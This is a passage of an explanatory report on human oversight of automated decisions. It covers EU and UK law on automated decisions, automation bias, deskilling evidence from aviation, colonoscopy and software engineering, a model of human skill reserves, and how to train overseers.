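Most of the list concerns power and knowledge, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The list does not mention fatigue, or a manager who rates officers by the number of claims they close. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, because the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when given flawed advice despite a 20-hour course on AI.

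Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. They also argue that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. In a benefits office, for example, the software provider can put a warning on the officer's screen, but the agency decides how many files the officer must finish each day.

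The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would miss 30 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9 percent. In practice they look at the same blurred picture, so the benefit is probably smaller. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

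*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures that the provider has indicated. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often present an organisational chart as proof that they have met the duty to assign oversight. A chart may show who has the authority to override a system, but not whether they know when to do so.

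Two of the systems discussed earlier would probably fall outside the Act. The official text, which Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which excludes air defence. It also defines an AI system as one that *infers* how to produce its output. Robodebt's averaging was a rule that people had written in advance, so a European copy would probably not qualify as an AI system. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

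### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its duties for high-risk systems took effect. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

One of the amendments weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke compares the two versions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

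| | Before the Omnibus | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff |
| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | No specific level that the organisation has to guarantee |
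| Help from public bodies | None in this article | Practical examples from the Commission, and recommendations with common objectives from the European AI Board |

Organisations must still do something. The old duty required only their best efforts, but those efforts had to be aimed at ensuring that staff knew enough. An agency can now argue that it has complied by offering a suitable course, even if some of its officers learned little from it. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the old version of the duty, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The forthcoming examples will show whether the Commission still expects more than reading instructions.

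The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until December 2027, a benefits agency must comply with the GDPR and the weaker Article 4, but not with the AI Act's rules on who may oversee a high-risk system.

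The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including a rewording of Article 22. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

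| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a solely automated decision | The GDPR doesn't define "solely", so courts and regulators interpret it | No meaningful human involvement |
| Significant decisions using ordinary personal data | Forbidden unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits them | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Significant decisions using sensitive data, such as health records | Forbidden, with narrower exceptions | Forbidden, with limited exceptions |
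| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

The British definition addresses quasi-automation directly, since a person who approves decisions without considering them is not meaningfully involved. But passing this test matters less now that the law generally permits fully automated decisions. A British agency could let a machine refuse a claim based on income data alone, provided the claimant could learn of the decision and have a person review it. The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers can do so by regulation for particular kinds of cases.

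### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two disputed American risk assessment tools. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems, and Washington State allowed certain uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions received "meaningful human review".

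Green understands why such rules appeal to legislators. Officials who apply policy to individuals have two conflicting aims, to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's circumstances. Requiring an algorithm for consistency and a human reviewer for discretion therefore looks like a sensible compromise. Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. Later experiments on reviewers mostly support him, although the child welfare workers and some of the bail judges did correct the algorithm's mistakes.

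His second objection follows from the first. If a legislature allows a doubtful algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, and the person can't do so effectively, the condition makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. It also shifts blame onto that person. When the benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim, it can say that an officer approved the refusal, and the supplier can say that its product was only advisory. The officer may have had only two minutes and a refusal code to judge the claim by. An Army board likewise blamed the tactical director for the second Patriot shooting.

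Green proposes *institutional oversight*, rather than having governments remove the reviewers and trust the machine, or give up algorithms entirely. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews the results. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and may use the system only after public review and approval.

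Green's proposal would have exposed Robodebt's assumption of steady earnings to critics before the government sent the first letter. But it depends on honest documents and on reviewers who care about the people affected. A government that expects large savings might publish a selective justification, and voters might approve a harsh system because they don't expect to ever need benefits themselves. Evidence from a trial can also go out of date when the cases change. The proposal moves the burden of proof to the institution that chooses the system, which seems right, but somebody would still need to check the system after it is approved.

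### What a right to review protects besides accuracy

Green's own article contains much of the material for a serious reply to his first objection. Even if a reviewer does not reduce the number of errors, a person may be entitled to have someone consider her circumstances, hear her side and give her reasons. Green cites the philosophical argument that treating individuals justly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising, and the legal concern that automated decisions threaten due process because people often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them. On this view, OQ had a grievance even if her score was accurate, because she could not find out how SCHUFA had calculated it.

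The reply justifies some kinds of review better than others. An officer who approves a refusal without reading it doesn't hear the claimant or consider her circumstances, so his approval protects neither her dignity nor the accuracy of the decision. The reply is a much stronger justification for a review that the claimant requests and in which she can present new facts, such as a payslip.

Such a review also risks less harm to claimants than checking every decision does. Suppose the machine refuses 200 people's claims, 10 of them wrongly. Forty people ask for a review, including 5 of the 10 who were wrongly refused. If the officer corrects 4 of those 5 refusals and wrongly pays one of the other 35 people, wrongful refusals fall from 10 to 6, and nobody who asked is worse off. But the other 5 people with a good claim never asked, perhaps because they did not understand the letter or assumed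 that the computer was right, so a right to review cannot replace checks on the machine itself.

### How do overseers prove that they are competent?

Every kind of review these laws require depends on the reviewer's competence, but the laws described here give little guidance on how to establish it. Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training but sets no examination, pass mark or retraining interval. Article 4 doesn't require any individual to reach a specific level of literacy. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention but doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications, and neither does the British test of meaningful involvement.

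An agency could train its officers once, in November 2027, and argue for years that it had met its duty. It would not have to find out what share of the machine's mistakes the officers catch or how many of its correct decisions they overturn. It also would not have to check whether an officer who could assess a claim unaided in 2027 can still do so in 2032, after five years of reading the machine's recommendations. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, require pilots and reactor operators to keep practising and to pass regular tests.

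## What happens to human skill when machines do the routine work?

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic warning in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, but her reasoning applies wherever people have to take over from a machine that fails.

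### How automation removes practice

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine. Operators do the remaining tasks, watch the machine, and take over in abnormal conditions. But the routine work gave them practice, so when they stop doing it, they begin to lose the skill they will need in an emergency.

One of Bainbridge's examples is moving a process to a new level, such as raising the temperature of a tank. An experienced operator makes few adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly. A beginner overshoots, overcorrects and leaves it swinging around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like the beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment.

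Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the plant, and this also fades. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and have ignored since. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom theory without exercises is a poor substitute. When Bainbridge wrote, automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills the next generation would have no chance to learn.

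The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, so controlling the plant probably requires unusual actions, and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in training operators.

Some operators seem to have wanted to practice manual control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch considers the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved.

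### Losing track of the situation

Operators can keep all their skills and still be unable to take over, because they don't know what the process is doing at that moment. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about it. Bainbridge calls this "working storage", and it takes time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

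Strauch cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. Such a difference can arise within a single shift, long before anyone forgets how to do the job.

Practice can restore a lost skill, but to learn what happened in the past ten minutes, an operator needs time, a good display or some part in the work before the failure. One way to distinguish lost skill from missing information is to give him the same case again with all the facts and plenty of time; if he solves it, he still has the skill.

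### Air France 447

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official account by the French air accident investigators (BEA), shows that lost skill is only one possible explanation for the crash of Air France flight 447. The crash seems to fit Bainbridge's argument because the autopilot did the routine flying and then left the pilots to handle the emergency.

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. In less than a minute it was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

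The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died. The original fault, false speed readings at the start, lasted no more than about a minute on any display.

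The BEA found that the copilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they expected the warning. They could not have learned this on routine flights either, because airline pilots did not fly by hand at cruising altitude, so to a large extent they had never acquired the skill they lacked.

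The airline's manual gave the copilots 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the BEA thinks they probably hadn't absorbed such material well enough. That fits Bainbridge's view of knowledge that people learn in a classroom and never use.

The crew also had a poor understanding of what was happening. No message on their screens clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, partly because he misinterpreted its shaking.

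The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the data valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded to the warning by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The captain had missed the beginning, so he had even less chance of working out why the aircraft was falling.

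The pilots may also have lost some skill. An internal Air France report had found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots flew poorly, and the BEA wrote that current training limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. But nobody had measured how well these copilots flew by hand before and after years of using an autopilot. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted the stall warning, which suggests a general weakness in training and cockpit design rather than an unusual decline in these three men's skills.

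### What pilots keep and what they lose

Tests of many pilots provide better evidence on how skills fade. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarise some of it in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues used a simulator to test airline pilots who relied on automation. The pilots had kept their manual control better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what to do next. A 1998 review of skill loss by Winfred Arthur and colleagues similarly found that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks demanding accuracy than for physical ones.

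Manual flying skill may fade without practice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it, or keener, from the start.

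If mental skills do fade faster, that is a problem for human oversight. Benefits officers do almost entirely mental work, including the kind of diagnosis that seems to suffer most. They may also be slow to notice the loss, because they can still operate the software fluently.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

Medicine offers a more direct measure of what people can do without the machine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen.

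*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared examinations that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which 19 experienced doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

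The study's design does not rule out other explanations. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors searched as well as before. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how an adenoma looks. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen may instead search less carefully without one. Less careful searching would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

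A later study did not find the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths of any type, including adenomas.)

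| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from before the AI to after it. Most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who had performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations before the AI but only 56 of 476 after it, which raised the group's average. The inexperienced doctors therefore do not seem to have learned much from the AI either.

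The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a true detection rate after AI as low as about 23 percent, a fall of five percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it, and their skill would then have had little reason to fade. A doctor who began to miss only very small polyps would also have kept the same detection rate. The Norwegian study is a good reason not to treat deskilling as inevitable, but it is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

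### Skills that people never acquire

The doctors in both studies learned to perform colonoscopies before they used AI. A person who learns a job with AI from the first day may never develop the skill to do it unaided.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those who had AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was 0.738 standard deviations, which would place the average engineer with AI at about the 23rd percentile of those without.

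Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that the engineers who engaged with the material while using AI tended to learn, and those who delegated the work to it tended not to. But the engineers chose how to work, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

Help from AI can also improve people's skills. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. The comparison between these groups has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people again chose how to use the tool.

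An agency can find out whether officers are losing a skill by testing the same people every year, but it needs a different test to discover that new officers never learned it. Suppose ten officers can each resolve 90 percent of payroll mismatches unaided. Every year one retires, and the replacement, who has always worked with the machine, can resolve 60 percent. After five years the office's average has fallen from 90 to 75 percent, although no individual officer has become worse.

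The problem may be especially awkward for people who supervise AI agents, because they may need the skills that the agents have taken over. In *AI Agents Push Humans out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that using agents can weaken the mental abilities that effective oversight requires. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports part of this argument, since an engineer who doesn't understand a library will find it harder to check an agent's use of it. The experiment doesn't show how much an experienced supervisor's ability declines over several years.

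### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to study how much skill an organisation will choose to maintain. In the model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. A software company might use such a checker to review changes to its code. Practice and training maintain people's skill but cost money.

The model uses *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone can distinguish wrong cases from correct ones. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration,

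*d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution*

The 0.25 is what people can manage without special training. If they may wrongly flag 5 percent of correct cases, then

*share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)*

where Φ converts a value on the normal curve into the proportion of the curve below it.

If the checker contributes only 2.25, increasing human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 raises detection from 53 to 87 percent, which may well justify the cost. If a much better checker contributes 16, the same increase in skill raises detection only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. While the better checker works, an organisation gets very little for its spending on skill, so it spends less.

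The consequences appear when the checker fails. The table gives the results after a long period in which it has worked without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

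When the best checker first fails, people detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would detect. The organisation immediately starts rebuilding their skill, and after ten periods it has nearly caught up with the others.

In the illustration, the organisation's managers foresee the loss of skill, and the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error. They knowingly accept a weak reserve because the better checker is worth having. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the least informative checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other organisation.

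An organisation that bears less of the harm from errors will maintain even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. A benefits agency has a similar incentive if a claimant loses her home after a wrongful refusal and the agency only has to spend time handling an appeal.

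A regulator could require enough skill to detect at least half of all errors at any time. In the illustration, this would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, whose everyday results also look best, and would not raise them for the other two.

### Why retraining is not a reserve

Gan and Gan point out that if managers wait until the checker fails to retrain people, the training cannot improve the decisions those people make before it takes effect.

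Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill in each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts with exactly 1, it has enough for the first decision, but its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To have at least 1 for all four decisions, it must start with

*1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372*

More generally, if a share *q* of the skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count, the starting level must be

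*level needed ÷ q^(L − 1)*

If training took 12 periods instead of four, the organisation would need to start with about 3.19. It needs less if trainees are already due to finish during the interruption, if qualified help arrives sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice.

### What nobody has measured

The 21.5 percent is not a forecast for any real organisation, because Gan and Gan invented the numbers to illustrate the model. A period in the model could be a week or a year, and nobody knows how fast a benefits officer loses the ability to detect a misfiled tax record.

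The main result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. Some tools make skill more valuable instead. A detailed scan may be worth more to an expert than to a beginner, and a hospital that bought a better scanner would then have reason to invest in expertise. In the model, skill and the checker are always substitutes if people are allowed to wrongly flag more than 2.28 percent of correct cases. Under a stricter limit, each can make the other more valuable when detection is low.

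The model covers only failures that people notice. If the cases change and the checker's accuracy falls without anyone noticing, the organisation won't know that it needs its reserve. Gan and Gan also leave out automation bias, which matters because people who defer to a working checker may contribute less than their skill would allow. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, which is optimistic if, for example, a software update both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

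The most important missing evidence is on whether less practice causes people to detect fewer errors later, and how long it takes to restore the skill. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, then periodically taking it away and testing everyone on cases with known errors. The tests would have to be large, because with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of *d′²* is about 0.8, more than twice the loss of 0.37 in one period in their illustration. An agency that retested a few officers on a small set of files could easily miss a real decline. Even regulators that require recent practice may not know how much people get. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator could not readily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

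### Which skills can people give up?

Maintaining a skill can harm the people the work is meant to serve. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI and in 39.5 percent with it. If they worked without AI to stay in practice, they might miss such polyps in roughly 76 more patients per 1,000. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, so practising unaided would probably do their patients little harm.

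Some skills are also no use in an emergency. Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is necessary when a failure develops within seconds, because nobody could work out what was happening in time. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do that too. Keeping an operator in practice for a rescue doesn't help in either case, because he would have either no time or no need to attempt it.

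Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve. It may have a second checker that doesn't fail with the first, or be able to suspend the service or bring in experts before the next important decision. It can also tolerate more false alarms for a while. If the organisation with the best checker let people wrongly flag 20 percent of correct cases instead of 5 percent, the share of errors they detect when the checker first fails would rise from 21.5 percent to 50.6 percent. In a benefits office, this would mean phoning many more employers until the system was working again.

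People can stop doing a task and still keep the ability to judge the result. Gan and Gan note that other exercises may replace the routine work through which people learned to detect errors. A programmer may no longer need to type every line of code, as long as she still practises finding faults in it. Organisations have to test, for each task, whether the exercises work as well as the old routine.

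Predicting which skills will remain unnecessary is harder. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars after satellite navigation made the skill seem obsolete, but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellite signals. The benefits agency can safely let its officers lose the habit of comparing columns of figures by hand, since any spreadsheet can do that. It could safely let them lose the ability to investigate a mismatch only if it could postpone the affected decisions whenever the machine failed. Postponement would harm a claimant who needs housing benefit to pay this month's rent, unless the agency paid her in the meantime.

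## What training prepares professionals to oversee automation?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had completed the Army's training and did what it had taught them. The Army board that investigated the two shootings criticised that training for "rote drills" that left out the "exercise of high-level judgment", and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) analyses what the drills lacked and what should replace them.

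### What drill taught the Patriot crews

Drill suits a job whose steps always come in the same order. Moving a Patriot battery and setting it up again is such a job, and an instructor can test it with a stopwatch and a list of errors. In an air battle, the crew must decide what to do next based on what appears on the screen, and several sequences of actions may work. The Army taught both jobs in much the same way. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass the test for every task and still not know how to fight the battle.

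In Rasmussen's terms, the crews practised rule-based behaviour for a job that sometimes requires knowledge-based behaviour. They learned how to respond when the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, but had little practice in questioning what it showed. Success at drills can also make crews overconfident, because they mistake mastering the routine for being ready for combat.

Hawley adds that the courses before 2003 focused on certifying soldiers to join a unit's crew rotation. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew has the authority to stop it.

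In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley explains that when his team reported to the Army in 2004, they chose to ask for more "expertise" instead of more "training". By expertise, they meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using deep knowledge of the equipment and tactics. People acquire it through *deliberate practice*, in which an expert watches them work on specific skills and explains why each decision was good or bad. A crew learns much less from playing through a simulated battle without a coach.

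This takes time, and Hawley and colleagues found that the Army allowed less of it than two comparable organisations.

| Job, as of 2006 | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot operator or control officer | About 8–9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28–40 months |

Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. At that rate, eight months is about 1,700 hours. But the longer programmes include periods of ordinary duty between courses, and Hawley and colleagues do not compare how many mistakes the different crews made. The table is good evidence that American crews had little preparation, but it can't show how many errors another year would have prevented.

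The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. Hawley and colleagues say a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they recognise it and start trying to beat the exercise. Simply adding the events of 2003 to the course could therefore turn them into two more drills for trainees to beat. The next failure will probably look different, so trainees need enough variety to learn to notice when something is wrong.

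The Army changed its training after 2003. Instructors added incidents like the two shootings and taught trainees how to query the system about how it had classified an object. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred when operational tests departed from the script. His team had also run a demonstration course based on deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational unit, and it did well by the team's own criteria. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

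### Three aims of training

Training can give an overseer knowledge of how the machine works, the skill to do the task without it, or practice in disagreeing with it. A benefits officer could have any one of these without the others.

| Aim | What the officer learns | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system | The machine reads monthly totals, so it often misjudges seasonal workers | He knows this but doesn't open the payslips |
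| Keeping the unaided skill | How to find out why two income figures differ | He never uses the skill because the machine's answer looks plausible |
| Practising disagreement | How to challenge and overrule a wrong recommendation | He overrules correct recommendations as well |

Hawley and colleagues adopt advice from the researchers John Lee and Katrina See on what operators should learn about the system: how reliable it is expected to be, what causes its failures and which situations make them more likely. Operators can then trust it in some situations and check it carefully in others. This depends on developers looking for failures and telling the crews about them, which did not happen with Patriot's classification errors. Even with this information, Hawley and colleagues doubt that well-prepared operators could always tell which kind of situation they were in.

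Automation can make it harder for beginners to learn to work unaided. On manual equipment, trainees can start with easy tasks and progress to harder ones, but an automated system does the easy tasks itself and may also filter out information that would help trainees learn to recognise patterns. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment, but leave the question to future experiments.

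Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two stages of their training. The odds ratio for the protective effect of more training was 0.09. If wrong advice misled the junior residents half the time, that ratio would mean it misled the senior ones about 8 percent of the time. The true effect could be much smaller, because the simulation had only 20 residents and used written cases instead of real images. Skill alone is also not enough. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong.

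### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Trainees can practise disagreeing with a machine by working with one that sometimes fails. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated process control system, using a decision aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

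Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, although the training did not eliminate complacency. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. More checking may therefore lead to fewer wrong decisions, but a correlation in so small a group can't establish this.

The benefit can be narrow. In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained another 24 people with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms relied on the alarm less and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and the training did not reduce how often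 people followed wrong ones.

The participants learned to distrust the function that had failed but still trusted the other. If a benefits officer practises only on fraudulent claims that the machine failed to flag, he may get better at spotting those and still approve wrongful refusals. His training needs to include both kinds of mistake.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, even among experts. This is compatible with the experiments, since exposure to failures can reduce a bias without preventing it. Simple practice may even make complacency worse if the aid works every time, because each session gives people another reason to stop checking.

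The same reasoning suggests that the benefit of one bad experience may fade during months of trouble-free work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested part of this in *Misuse of automation* by varying how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether it was their first or second failure. They found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences. A single experiment is too short to show whether those effects would last a year on the job, so an agency would have to retest its own officers.

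### What courses on AI have shown

AI literacy courses usually focus on knowledge of the system. The 20-hour course that preceded the Pakistani trial covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who had taken the course still scored about 14 points lower when some of ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

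The trial in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) was carefully designed. The doctors who scored the answers did not know which advice each participant had received, and the researchers set their analysis plan before the trial began, so they could not choose the most striking analysis afterwards. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Participants lost 14 points from bad advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 30, the course helped a great deal, but if they would also have lost 14, it didn't help at all.

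*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also included only participants who had already been trained to use language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI literacy training. The training may help them catch the model's mistakes, or it may help them write better prompts and accept more of its good advice.

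To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign the course itself at random and give trained and untrained doctors a mixture of right and wrong advice. They could then see whether trained doctors rejected more of the wrong advice, and whether they also rejected more of the right advice.

The 72 doctors in the later trial had also had AI training, yet they did better when they saw a benchmark figure and a traffic light showing how accurate the model's answer was likely to be. This suggests that the training had left mistakes that a better display could prevent.

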